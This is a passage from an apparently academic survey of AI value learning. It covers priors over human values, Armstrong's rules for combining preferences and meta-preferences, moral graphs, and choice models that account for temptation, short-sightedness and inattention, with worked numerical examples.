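People also share a biology, which a learner might use to infer something about a person from any culture. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed looking for human values in the emotional systems that mammals have in common. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) lists seven such systems: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. It argues that a more informative prior would let an AI system learn from fewer examples and so do less harm while it learns. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) adds human cognition and several millennia of culture as components of human values. The list of seven systems does not by itself give a probability for each value system.

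In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the evolved human adaptations that concern preferences about outcomes. These include a liking for flowers and for temperatures around 75°F, as well as a sense of fairness and the other compromises that let people live together. Dearnaley presents this as a target for future research and grants that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible but untested stories.

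Even a complete evolutionary psychology would leave much of the prior undetermined. Dearnaley argues that evolved moral intuitions give only a rough partial ordering of outcomes. Killing everyone clearly ranks as bad, but the intuitions are compatible with many different trade-offs between individual rights and group cohesion. A prior built on them would make some utility functions very improbable but would hardly distinguish among the rest, and most of the differences between people's values lie within that remaining set. In the discussion of the post, Dearnaley adds that one description of human values fits in the genome. That limits their complexity, but the limit is loose because the human genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, and a genome produces values only in combination with an upbringing.

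Dearnaley also discusses evolved desires that no longer suit people's surroundings, such as the love of sugar and fat. Most people who love sugar don't want to die from eating it, and Dearnaley regards the willingness to reflect on one's values and change them as another evolved value. If that is right, a prior should make it likely that most people disown some of their desires.

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) proposes a three-level explanation of how humans come to hold such different values. Basic values, such as food, pain and social esteem, are built in. Contextual values are things people learn to pursue because they lead to basic values in a certain setting. Ultimate values, such as conquest or the pursuit of knowledge, are rules that seem to lead to basic values across many settings. In this account, the brain chooses among ultimate values by Bayesian inference,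 inferring which one is most probable given that the outcome is rewarding.

In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great considers conquest, philosophy and luxury. The table below gives his probability of a rewarding outcome under each, in three places.

| Ultimate value | Battlefield | Palace | Agora (public square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

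If Alexander spends equal time in each place, the rows add up to 2.2, 1.1 and 1.1, so equal priors would give posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Rigoli gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so Alexander must have favoured some options beforehand. Rigoli's figures make conquest seven times as probable as philosophy, but with equal priors it could be at most 4.5 times as probable, however he divided his time among the three places. He chooses conquest and then pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would reward him more often.

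The prior in this calculation is Alexander's own, not that of an observer trying to learn what he values. An observer could use the theory to build a prior by asking which ultimate values would have brought rewards in the places where a person grew up. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) extends the approach to how culture shapes the values people acquire.

Rigoli's theory also bears on de Font-Reaulx's network, in which people hold many values for the sake of a few others. According to Rigoli, things people first value as means become ends, so Alexander would keep wanting territory even if it stopped bringing him admiration. If Rigoli is right, a learner that assumed adults have few intrinsic values because people are born with few would be wrong. However, Rigoli's numbers are illustrative and don't test the theory.

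### Language models

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text about what people want, so a learner can get a prior from it. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, did this for seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Where the choices involved prices, they prompted Qwen3-32B with questions whose answers have meaningful units, such as how many Swiss francs a given traveller would pay to save an hour. They converted the answers into weights in a noisily rational choice model, put a normal distribution around each weight, and updated the distributions by Bayes' rule as the person made choices.

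Before being updated on any choices, this prior predicted people's decisions better than an uninformed prior on all seven sets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gain was for trips in London, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 61.9%. The uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would have scored about 25%, because it centred every weight on zero, and averaging over such weights favours options with extreme features.

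Arcanjo and colleagues also compared the language model's prior with surveys. On a measure that penalises misplaced confidence, the prior did about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people, depending on the subject. On plain accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about 6 people on every set except beer, where it matched one of about 65. Giving the model the individual's age, income and so on added little on most sets, so the model mainly supplied information about the typical person.

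The uncertainty ranges the model gave were far too narrow. In tests on the Swiss travel data, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about sixteenfold before the learner could update at a reasonable speed. They also tried using the spread among eight repeated answers, but this made the prior too narrow as well. In the end they ignored the model's uncertainty and set a single width themselves.

This is good evidence that language models can estimate roughly how people trade time against money. None of the seven sets tests whether they can estimate how common it is for people to care about pigs, or to wish they cared less about money.

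### People with unusual values

A prior based on the typical person can lead to wrong guesses about everyone else. In the earlier example, 80% of people care about pigs. Suppose the learner watches each person for one morning and then makes its best guess. Seeing the person eat bacon lowers the odds that they care from 4:1 to 4:3. Any other breakfast has probability 0.8 for people who care and 0.4 for people who don't, so it raises the odds to 8:1. The learner guesses that the person cares in both cases, so it is right about 80% of people but wrong about everyone who doesn't care.

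With an even prior, the learner would guess from the breakfast alone. It would guess correctly for 80% of those who care and 60% of those who don't, or 76% overall. The population prior is therefore better on average but much worse for the minority, which a researcher who reported only the average would miss. A rarer value takes more observations to detect. If one person in a thousand holds it, and each observation triples the odds in its favour, the learner needs seven observations before it thinks the value more likely than not.

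Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, compared ways of learning which teaching style a student prefers, using students simulated by a language model. They scored each method on a scale where random choices get 0 and the best possible choices get 100. One existing method learns an average student and uses it as the starting point for each new one. On one group of students, it scored 23, while starting from scratch with each student scored 30. Puech and colleagues suggest that the average fitted some students badly. On two other groups, the same method beat starting from scratch by about 10 points.

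Puech and colleagues' own method scored between 44 and 48 on all three groups. It learns both what students have in common and how they vary, and it reserves part of the prior for students unlike any in its data. After n students, the reserved share is at least 20/(20 + n), or one sixth after a hundred. When they replaced the learned variation with a single narrow type, the shortfall from the best possible choices grew by 9 to 30%. For people with unusual values, the width of the prior may matter more than its centre.

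### Common values and good values

The 80% in the example is an estimate of how many people care about pigs, and it doesn't depend on whether they are right to care. A prior used to infer someone's values has to reflect how common those values are, not how good they are. Suppose the learner's designers admire concern for animals and raise the prior on it from 0.8 to 0.95. After the learner updates on Ana's bacon, the posterior is 0.86 instead of 0.57. The designers have learned nothing more about Ana, but the learner is now more confident that she has a concern she may lack. If it also gives good values extra weight when deciding how to act, it will count their goodness twice.

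The opposite mistake is to treat a common value as a good one because the prior favours it. Dearnaley says that the evolutionary proposal describes what people value, not what they ought to value. A reader of the post objected that a prior drawn from evolution would favour loyalty to one's own tribe, since universal concern for others is a late development. This may describe people accurately, but it becomes a problem if someone intends to use the prior to guide what an AI system promotes.

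The fact that a value is widespread is some evidence that it is good only if something links the two, such as evolution having favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Some philosophers might defend that account, but Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, rejects it on scientific grounds.

How common a desire is can mislead even about whether people approve of having it. A prior learned from surveys of people's choices, like those on cars and cameras, reflects how common a desire is, whether or not people welcome it. If most people in Ana's town eat bacon and half of them wish they didn't want it, a prior fitted to what they eat for breakfast will include their desire for bacon but not their wish to be rid of it.

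## How approval and disapproval among values are represented

A learner can assign a probability to Ana's wish to lose her taste for bacon only if its candidate value systems can represent that wish. Armstrong (2018), in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, proposes a notation that can represent such wishes and a rule for turning a person's conflicting values into a single reward function.

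### Weights and endorsements

Armstrong treats statements that a person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon" or "I want to keep slim", as values. Each value v has a weight w(v), zero or more, which measures how strongly the person holds it or would come to hold it on reflection. Its endorsement of x, written e(v, x), ranges from −1 (full disapproval) to 1 (full approval), where x can be a reward, such as eating bacon, or another value. "I like eating bacon" gives the bacon reward an endorsement of +1, while the meta-preference "I don't want to want bacon" gives the value "I like eating bacon" an endorsement of −1. Armstrong sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero to avoid the most obvious kind of circularity.

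A reader asked why the post needs two kinds of number, and why a value that someone has considered and rejected gets a weight of zero rather than a negative weight. Armstrong replied with three example attitudes: "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". If R is the reward for being thin, the first attitude endorses R, the second endorses its opposite, −R, and the third rejects both.

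The rule for adding up rewards keeps these attitudes apart. The final weight of a reward R is

max(0, Σ_v w(v) × e(v, R))

and −R gets a separate sum of its own. Suppose a man wants to be thin with weight 0.5. If he also wants to be fat with weight 0.7, perhaps for an acting role, the two partly cancel and leave 0.2 in favour of getting fat. If he instead wishes, with weight 0.7, that he didn't care, the sum for thinness is 0.5 − 0.7, which the floor raises to zero, and he ends up with no preference either way. Without the floor, his wish not to care about his weight would turn into a wish to gain some.

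This notation can easily represent Frankfurt's three addicts. All three have a heavily weighted craving. The unwilling addict also has a value that disapproves of the craving, the willing addict has one that approves of it, and the wanton addict has neither.

### Averaging over every order

When one value disowns another, the second should lose some weight. How much it loses depends on the weight of the first, which may in turn depend on what other values endorse or disown. Armstrong deals with this by putting the values in some order and adjusting them one at a time:

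adjusted weight of v = max(0, w(v) + Σ_u e(u, v) × adjusted weight of u)

The sum covers only the values u that come before v. The learner repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

Armstrong uses the example of bacon against slimness, which also fits Ana. Suppose she likes bacon with weight 0.6, wants to be slim with weight 0.5, and has a meta-preference with weight 0.4 against her liking for bacon, with an endorsement of −1. Without the meta-preference, bacon outweighs slimness. The three values have six possible orders. In three of them, the meta-preference comes before bacon and reduces bacon's weight to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the other three, bacon comes first and its weight stays at 0.6. Bacon's average weight is 0.4, so slimness now outweighs it.

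Now suppose the disapproval is mutual. Ana enjoys her food and, from that standpoint, thinks her guilt about it is silly, with an endorsement of −1. When the meta-preference comes first, it keeps its 0.4 and bacon falls to 0.2. When bacon comes first, it keeps its 0.6 and the meta-preference falls to 0.4 − 0.6, which the floor raises to zero. The averages are 0.4 for bacon and 0.2 for the meta-preference. Bacon's average is the same as when the disapproval was one-sided, because bacon already kept its full weight whenever it came first.

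Armstrong was aiming for an adequate rule, not an elegant one, and says of this part of the mathematics that "there is no real insight here". *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* sets two conditions for an adequate result. The result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value or meta-preference must strongly influence it unless strongly opposed by the person's other values.

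The averaging rule probably does not always meet the second condition, because a single disapproval, however strong, can remove at most half of a value's weight. For example, an unwilling addict might have a craving of weight 0.9, a desire to abstain of weight 0.3, and a loathing of the craving of weight 5. The craving drops to zero in half of the orders but stays at 0.9 in the rest, so it averages 0.45 and still outweighs the desire to abstain.

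Approval has no such limit. If the same meta-preference also endorses the desire to abstain, that desire rises to 5.3 in half of the orders and averages 2.8, well above the craving. This may better describe Frankfurt's addict, who wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. But if someone loathes a craving and has no particular rival desire to promote, the craving is only halved.

The result also depends on how the learner divides up a person's disapproval. One disapproval of weight 1.2 leaves Ana's liking for bacon at 0.3. Two separate disapprovals of weight 0.6, one out of concern for her figure and one out of concern for pigs, leave it at 0.2, because the liking keeps its weight only when it comes before both. Ana's remark "I wish I didn't" could also mean that she disowns the bacon reward and not her liking for it. If the learner reads it that way, the averaging doesn't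 apply and the full 0.4 is subtracted, which leaves 0.2.

Frankfurt's physician, who wants to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand addicts, is a harder case for the rule. Suppose the physician has no craving and a wish to have one with weight 0.4. The craving then gets a weight of 0.4 in half of the orders, or 0.2 on average. The final reward function therefore favours taking the drug, which the physician may not want to do.

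### Meta-preferences that refer only to lower levels

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong changed the rule so that each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it. The agenda starts from comparisons that people make in their own mental models. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises the method as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down. The learner settles the highest level first, uses the result to adjust the weights one level down, and continues until it reaches ordinary preferences.

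A fixed order removes the need for averaging, so Ana's meta-preference subtracts its full 0.4 from bacon, leaving 0.2, and the addict's loathing reduces the craving to zero. But higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower-level ones. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to conform to some standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

*Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) works through the procedure for an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to a cube in the egg bin with weight 20. It also prefers the cube bin to the floor, and the floor to the egg bin, with weight 12 each. These weights are slightly inconsistent, because the two steps via the floor add up to 24 rather than 20. The procedure finds the rewards that come closest to satisfying all three preferences,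 giving stronger preferences more influence. The resulting rewards are 10.46 for a cube in the right bin and −10.46 for a cube in the wrong one. The robot's preferences about eggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the corresponding reward is 8.60.

The robot has two meta-preferences. One, with weight 1, is that it should care about cubes and eggs equally. This lowers each of the three cube preferences by 1 and raises each of the egg preferences by 1. Repeating the calculation with the new weights gives rewards of about 9.84 and 9.22, so the gap shrinks from 1.86 to 0.62. Giving this meta-preference a weight of 1.5 would have closed the gap.

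The other meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter. The robot also dislikes having cubes on a conveyor belt that carries them out of the room (weight 2) and dislikes anything moving further along the belt (weight 1). Without the meta-preference, these two dislikes together produce a penalty of 4.44 for each cube that leaves the room. The meta-preference removes this penalty because it lowers the weight of every preference that isn't about bins by up to 2. A single meta-preference can therefore cancel any number of small preferences, however large their total. That may be acceptable for a robot whose dislike of conveyor belts is an accident of its design, but it would be less acceptable for a person if the small preferences were, say, fondnesses for a hundred different acquaintances.

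The robot can also have a preference about the procedure itself, for example that preferences it states inconsistently should count for less. Subtracting each preference's standard deviation from its weight gives rewards of 9 and 8.40, and the procedure mixes this result with the earlier one. The proportions depend on the standard procedure's starting weight, which the robot's preferences don't determine.

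All the weights in the model are invented. The post's author would have preferred to use a real machine-learning system with overlapping and slightly contradictory preferences, but couldn't find a good example. The model shows that the procedure can be carried out and what side effects it has, but it provides no evidence that people's preferences have this layered form.

### Loops

The layered rule forbids loops, so it can record Ana's scorn for her own guilt only by adding a further meta-preference one level above the guilt.

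A reader of Armstrong's 2018 post suggested instead that values at each level endorse or disown only those one level below, and that the learner keep adding levels and use the weights that the values settle at. This amounts to repeated rounds in which the learner adjusts all the original weights at once, using the other values' weights from the previous round. Ana's liking for bacon and her guilt start at 0.6 and 0.4. Their weights are 0.2 and 0 after the first round, 0.6 and 0.2 after the second, 0.4 and 0 after the third, and 0.6 and 0 from the fourth round on.

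| Rule, when bacon and the meta-preference disown each other | Bacon | Meta-preference | Slimness | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Slimness |
| Meta-preferences refer only to lower levels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Slimness |
| Repeated adjustment | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | Bacon |

If the two conflicting values both started at 0.5, repeated adjustment would never settle. Both would drop to zero, where neither could lower the other, so both would return to 0.5 and the cycle would repeat. The reader expected such cases and thought the failure to settle might be a reasonable way to represent a real contradiction. Averaging gives both values 0.25, which is tidier but hides the conflict between Ana's values.

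### Values about the result

Some values concern the result of combining all of a person's values. Armstrong describes people who hold total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. These people strongly prefer a morality that is 100% total utilitarianism to one that is 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. A weighted sum of their values can't satisfy this preference unless every other value has a weight of exactly zero.

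Under the 2019 agenda, a person can choose to have the calculation give extra weight to simple preferences, but a demand that the final result be simple doesn't fit the procedure. The extra weight causes a problem because preferences about simplicity can themselves be simple. "I want a simple moral system" could increase its own weight, and "I want complexity in my values" could undermine itself.

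Many people would reject on principle a machine's account of what they really value, because they don't want to be told what to do. Since they disapprove of the answer itself, the learner needs the answer to finish listing their endorsements, but it needs that list to compute the answer. Armstrong isn't sure how serious this problem is. If a person would object equally to every answer, the learner can ignore the objection because it doesn't favour any of them. If they would object to some answers more than others, the learner can weigh the objection against other considerations.

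A more basic doubt is whether meta-preferences are a distinct category. When Armstrong tried the process out by ranking the Star Wars films, he noticed three apparent meta-preferences: he disliked circular rankings, preferred criteria he could defend in public, and wanted to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. The last looks like an ordinary preference about a film. Armstrong concluded that if the category is unclear, that part of the agenda needs more work. One reader went further and doubted that people's preferences have any systematic structure beyond some statistical regularities.

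Ana's wish not to want bacon may just be her wish to be slim in another form. If so, a learner that records slimness at 0.5 and a separate disapproval of bacon at 0.4 has counted one concern twice. Without the double counting, bacon outweighs slimness, 0.6 to 0.5.

### Thick models of value

An endorsement of −1 records that Ana disapproves of eating bacon, but not whether she came to disapprove by thinking about pigs or by seeing many diet advertisements. Edelman and colleagues object that preference orderings leave out people's reasons, and they make a similar complaint about meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences by adding meta-preferences or by excluding preferences formed under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to say which conditions distort a person's choices, and that preferences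 alone can't supply the answer.

One proposal, "thick models of value", restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are right, much as a grammar limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. One possible restriction, on a value's form, is that the person must consider it part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Another is that the value must be connected to real practices, for example by having emerged from people's struggles with moral situations. A model might also require that a value remain beneficial from many people's standpoints, as honesty tends to, or that it improve on an earlier value by correcting an error or omission in it.

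Any of these would help separate Ana's concern for pigs from the effects of advertising. They would also exclude many cravings from the list of values, but a learner needs those cravings to explain why the unwilling addict keeps taking the drug. The learner could still use a thick model to decide which inferred desires to take as guidance. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

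### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe one implementation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and one that is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because the first doesn't reflect what matters to them.

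Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering it. Someone who began with a slogan might end up with a more specific value, such as helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.

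The participants then judged which values were wiser. In the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories, each about a person who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

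They used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for ranking web pages, to find the best values in each context. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, then D gets some credit from both judgements. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among people who had had or considered an abortion, rose towards the top of this ranking as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

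The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. This is some evidence that people can agree on which values are wiser, even on divisive questions. But the arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs, so loops had few chances to appear. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect the result. They have no method for resolving loops. They ignored the arrows in the one they found, and suggest voting or separate personalised models for such cases.

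An arrow in a moral graph resembles an endorsement but differs in ways that matter for inference. Unlike Armstrong's endorsements, it belongs to a context, so it could represent both Ana's disapproval of bacon at home and her acceptance of it at her grandmother's table. But it always compares two values, so it can't represent someone who wants to lose a desire without replacing it. It also records what most people think. Although 89% of participants considered their own value's position in the graph fair, the graph doesn't show which of their values a particular participant would disown.

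### What the learner infers and what it has to choose

These proposals use endorsement in two ways. The first is as a claim about the person. Evidence can make it more or less probable that Ana disapproves of her liking for bacon. The second is as an input to a rule for how much her disapproval should reduce bacon's influence on what a helper does for her. Averaging leaves bacon a weight of 0.4 and the layered rule leaves it 0.2, and the same facts about Ana are compatible with both, so the rule has to be chosen.

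Suppose the learner assigns a 40% probability to Ana having the meta-preference. Under averaging, the expected weight of bacon is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so bacon narrowly outweighs slimness. Under the layered rule, it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44, so slimness outweighs bacon. More evidence about Ana would change the 40% but wouldn't show which rule is correct.

A person might also have views about how her values should be combined. Armstrong's 2018 proposal lets values endorse or reject whole rules for combining values, and mixes the rules accordingly. But the learner needs a starting rule to decide how much weight each endorsement gets. Armstrong also doubts that many people have strong opinions on the subject, and suspects that most who do are trying to favour a particular object-level value.

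Letting people's own meta-preferences decide is itself contestable. In the discussion of *A theory of human values*, a critic objects that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that Armstrong's scheme would lock in their values before anyone has worked out how to do philosophy well. Armstrong replies that in such cases ordinary preferences should get more weight than meta-preferences. That may be sensible, but the designer is then making the judgement instead of the person, which Edelman and colleagues say always happens in the end.

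### A prior over endorsement structures

A learner that infers endorsements by Bayes' rule needs a prior over them as well as over weights. With n values there are n(n − 1) possible endorsements of one value by another, which is 6 for Ana's three values and 90 for ten. If each endorsement can be positive, negative or absent, ten values have about 10^43 possible patterns of endorsement, not counting differences in strength.

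The prior must therefore specify how common endorsements are, and a simple assumption can badly mislead the learner. Suppose the learner gives each possible disapproval a probability of 10%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of Ana's other values disapproves of her liking for bacon is then 19% with three values in total, 61% with ten, and 95% with thirty. The learner would become nearly certain that Ana disowns this liking merely because it had made a longer list of her values. It could avoid this by fixing the expected number of disapprovals per value, whatever the length of the list.

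The prior would also have to specify how strong endorsements tend to be and what they correlate with. People may be more likely to disown strong cravings than weak ones, and someone who disowns one appetite may well disown others. The prior would also need to include how probable loops are and how many people, like the wanton addict, have no attitude to their desires. Records of what people buy or eat won't provide these numbers. Answers like those used to build the moral graph might provide a few, since the share of people who judge one value wiser than another roughly indicates how likely a new person is to agree.

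None of these proposals includes such a prior. Armstrong's 2018 post assumes that the learner can find the weights and endorsements if it has the right normative assumptions, and the toy model takes them as given. The reader who proposed repeated adjustment also suggested trying Bayesian learning on a simple problem with "some reasonable prior over values/value endorsements", but didn't say what a reasonable one would be. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model of moral learning has a prior over weights, but everyone in it shares the same meta-preferences, so a learner that used it could never discover that one person disowns a desire that another endorses.

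## How values and endorsements show in behaviour

To infer Ana's values from her breakfasts, a learner needs a choice model as well as a prior over value systems. The choice model gives the probability of each behaviour under each candidate value system. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a prior over human preferences is "of little use" alone, because the rule for updating it contains almost the whole problem. He is replying to people who suggest giving an AI system such a prior and letting it update.

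In the earlier example, the prior was that 80% of people care about pigs, and the choice model was the probability of eating bacon, 0.2 for those who care and 0.6 for everyone else. Together they give a joint prior over values and behaviour: 0.16 for caring and eating bacon, 0.64 for caring and eating something else, 0.12 for not caring and eating bacon, and 0.08 for not caring and eating something else. Once Ana eats bacon, only the two cases with bacon remain possible, and rescaling 0.16 and 0.12 to sum to 1 gives the earlier 0.57 probability that she cares about pigs. If people who care about pigs ate bacon as often as everyone else, perhaps because they eat what their household cooks, seeing Ana eat it would leave that probability at 0.8.

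Armstrong wants a joint prior over all reward functions and policies. He calls the assumption that connects the two a bridging law. A common bridging law is that people know their own reward function and are noisily rational, which is false. A true one would be that people are biased and have an imperfect impression of what they value, but this is too vague to give a probability to any particular action. Someone has to specify the biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that they can't be inferred from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise concludes that methods which use only behaviour depend on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

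### False beliefs and temptation

The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random, so it infers a preference from a mistake that someone keeps making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

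Evans and colleagues described each candidate person by a utility function, a set of beliefs that might be false, a level of noise, and a way of discounting the future. Their learner inferred all of these together. They used a hyperbolic discounting rule, which multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. The usual discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because each extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

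In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 when she arrives and −8 one step later, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. The shop is six steps away and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, with k = 1, the doughnut's discounted value is 10/7 − 8/8 = 0.43 and the café's is 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82. At the door of the shop, the doughnut's is 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café's is 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.17.

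Alice is what economists call naive, because she doesn't foresee the change. Beth has the same utilities but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own future choices correctly. She takes a route to the café that avoids the shop. If that route is four steps longer, the café is still worth 0.58 to her, more than the doughnut.

If the learner knows that Alice has accurate beliefs and chooses with little noise, her path implies that she values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. Beth's detour is more ambiguous. She may have been avoiding temptation, or heading for a noodle shop on the way without knowing that it was closed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes later methods that also infer a person's false beliefs about how the world works.

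Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three episodes in which a person went to the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Their model, which included temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 27 (54%) agreed, which is close to chance. In another experiment, 120 judges who had already seen the person choose the café rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two paths. Another 71 judges without that background more often wrote of false beliefs or simple preferences.

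In these experiments, people's explanations of behaviour roughly matched the model's. This doesn't show that either is right, because Alice and Beth were fictional and had no real preferences to check the explanations against. The model also treats the undiscounted total as what Alice wants and the discounting as a bias. Someone who prioritises the present on principle might reject that normative assumption.

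### Biases that help and biases that mislead

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that whether a biased person is harder to learn from than a rational one depends on whether the learner knows the bias. They simulated people who were noisy, short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses, or deluded about how much they controlled, by altering one part at a time of the standard calculation of an optimal policy. They put these people in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the learner the correct model of how each person chose. For every type of bias except a distorted response to gains and losses, at least one setting made the reward function easier to infer than fully rational behaviour did.

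In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and the learner has to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. Guessing uniformly among the four gives a loss of 1.386. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, the loss was 1.383, so the learner learned almost nothing, because these drivers merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. The loss fell to 0.824 when they planned five steps ahead. At three steps it was 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about one half for the true reward function. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally.

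Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Suppose Alice prefers the café but stops for doughnuts five days running. The learner starts with even odds between "prefers the café by one unit" and "prefers doughnuts by one unit". If it treats her as noisily rational with α = 1, each doughnut stop multiplies the odds for the café by 0.27/0.73. After five days, it gives the truth a probability of 0.7%, so it would have done better to keep its prior.

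A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped. But all the people in these tests were simulated, and each had a single bias that the researchers had specified.

### Richer models of how people choose

People can plan badly because they overlook things, as well as because they are short-sighted. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan as if some of the objects around them weren't there. One simulated driver tended to overlook ice. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learner to 100 of its journeys, allowing for noise, a different discount rate and a liking for ice. The fitted driver still behaved differently from the original and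 sometimes failed to reach its goal. None of the adjustments to the reward that they tried could make up for leaving inattention out of the choice model.

Their own method recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, from the equivalent of 12 minutes' driving each. In a simpler simulated world, a tendency to ignore parked cars was hard to measure because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers paid attention to them anyway. The method infers biases from rewards the learner is assumed to know already, whereas finding out what Ana values requires inferring the rewards.

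Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred both at once. Their subjects were three language models playing games about contributing to a common good or sharing a resource. The choice model combines several flaws:

P(a) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) P_full(a) + ω P_one(a)] + ε/n

Here ω is the probability that the player looks only one step ahead, and ε is the probability of a lapse, when the player picks randomly among n actions. P_full and P_one are noisily rational choice rules with and without long-range planning, and both allow for a habit of repeating the last action. Suppose a player has 11 options, ω = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, and gives 4 tokens with probability 0.5 when planning fully and 0.1 when looking only one step ahead. Then P(4 tokens) = 0.9 × (0.35 + 0.03) + 0.1/11 = 0.35.

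Each language model's prompt specified what to care about, so the researchers could check their estimates against it. Players told to care only about their own payoff had an average estimated altruism of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those told to care only about their partner's had 0.93. For players told to care only about the environment, however, the estimated weight on it was 0.88 and 0.99 in two games but 0.42 in the third. Either the players' priorities changed between games or the choice model estimated them wrongly. Estimating preferences and decision-making flaws together also predicted new choices better than assuming near-perfect planning. But a small contribution can come from selfishness or from failing to think ahead, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

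A learner might instead try to identify unreliable choices and give them less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applied this to training language models on comparisons between answers. A second language model estimated how likely each judgement was to reflect a known bias, and the method lowered the rationality parameter for suspect judgements. In the largest test, three-quarters of the judgements favoured the biased answer. The resulting model answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training and under 2% with a fixed parameter. A fixed parameter can do little to help because changing it mostly rescales the rewards without changing which answer scores higher.

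The improvement depended on whether the second model could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias the model detected best, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. The test also used questions with known right answers, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, whereas nobody has an answer key for whether Ana should have bacon. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a machine overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

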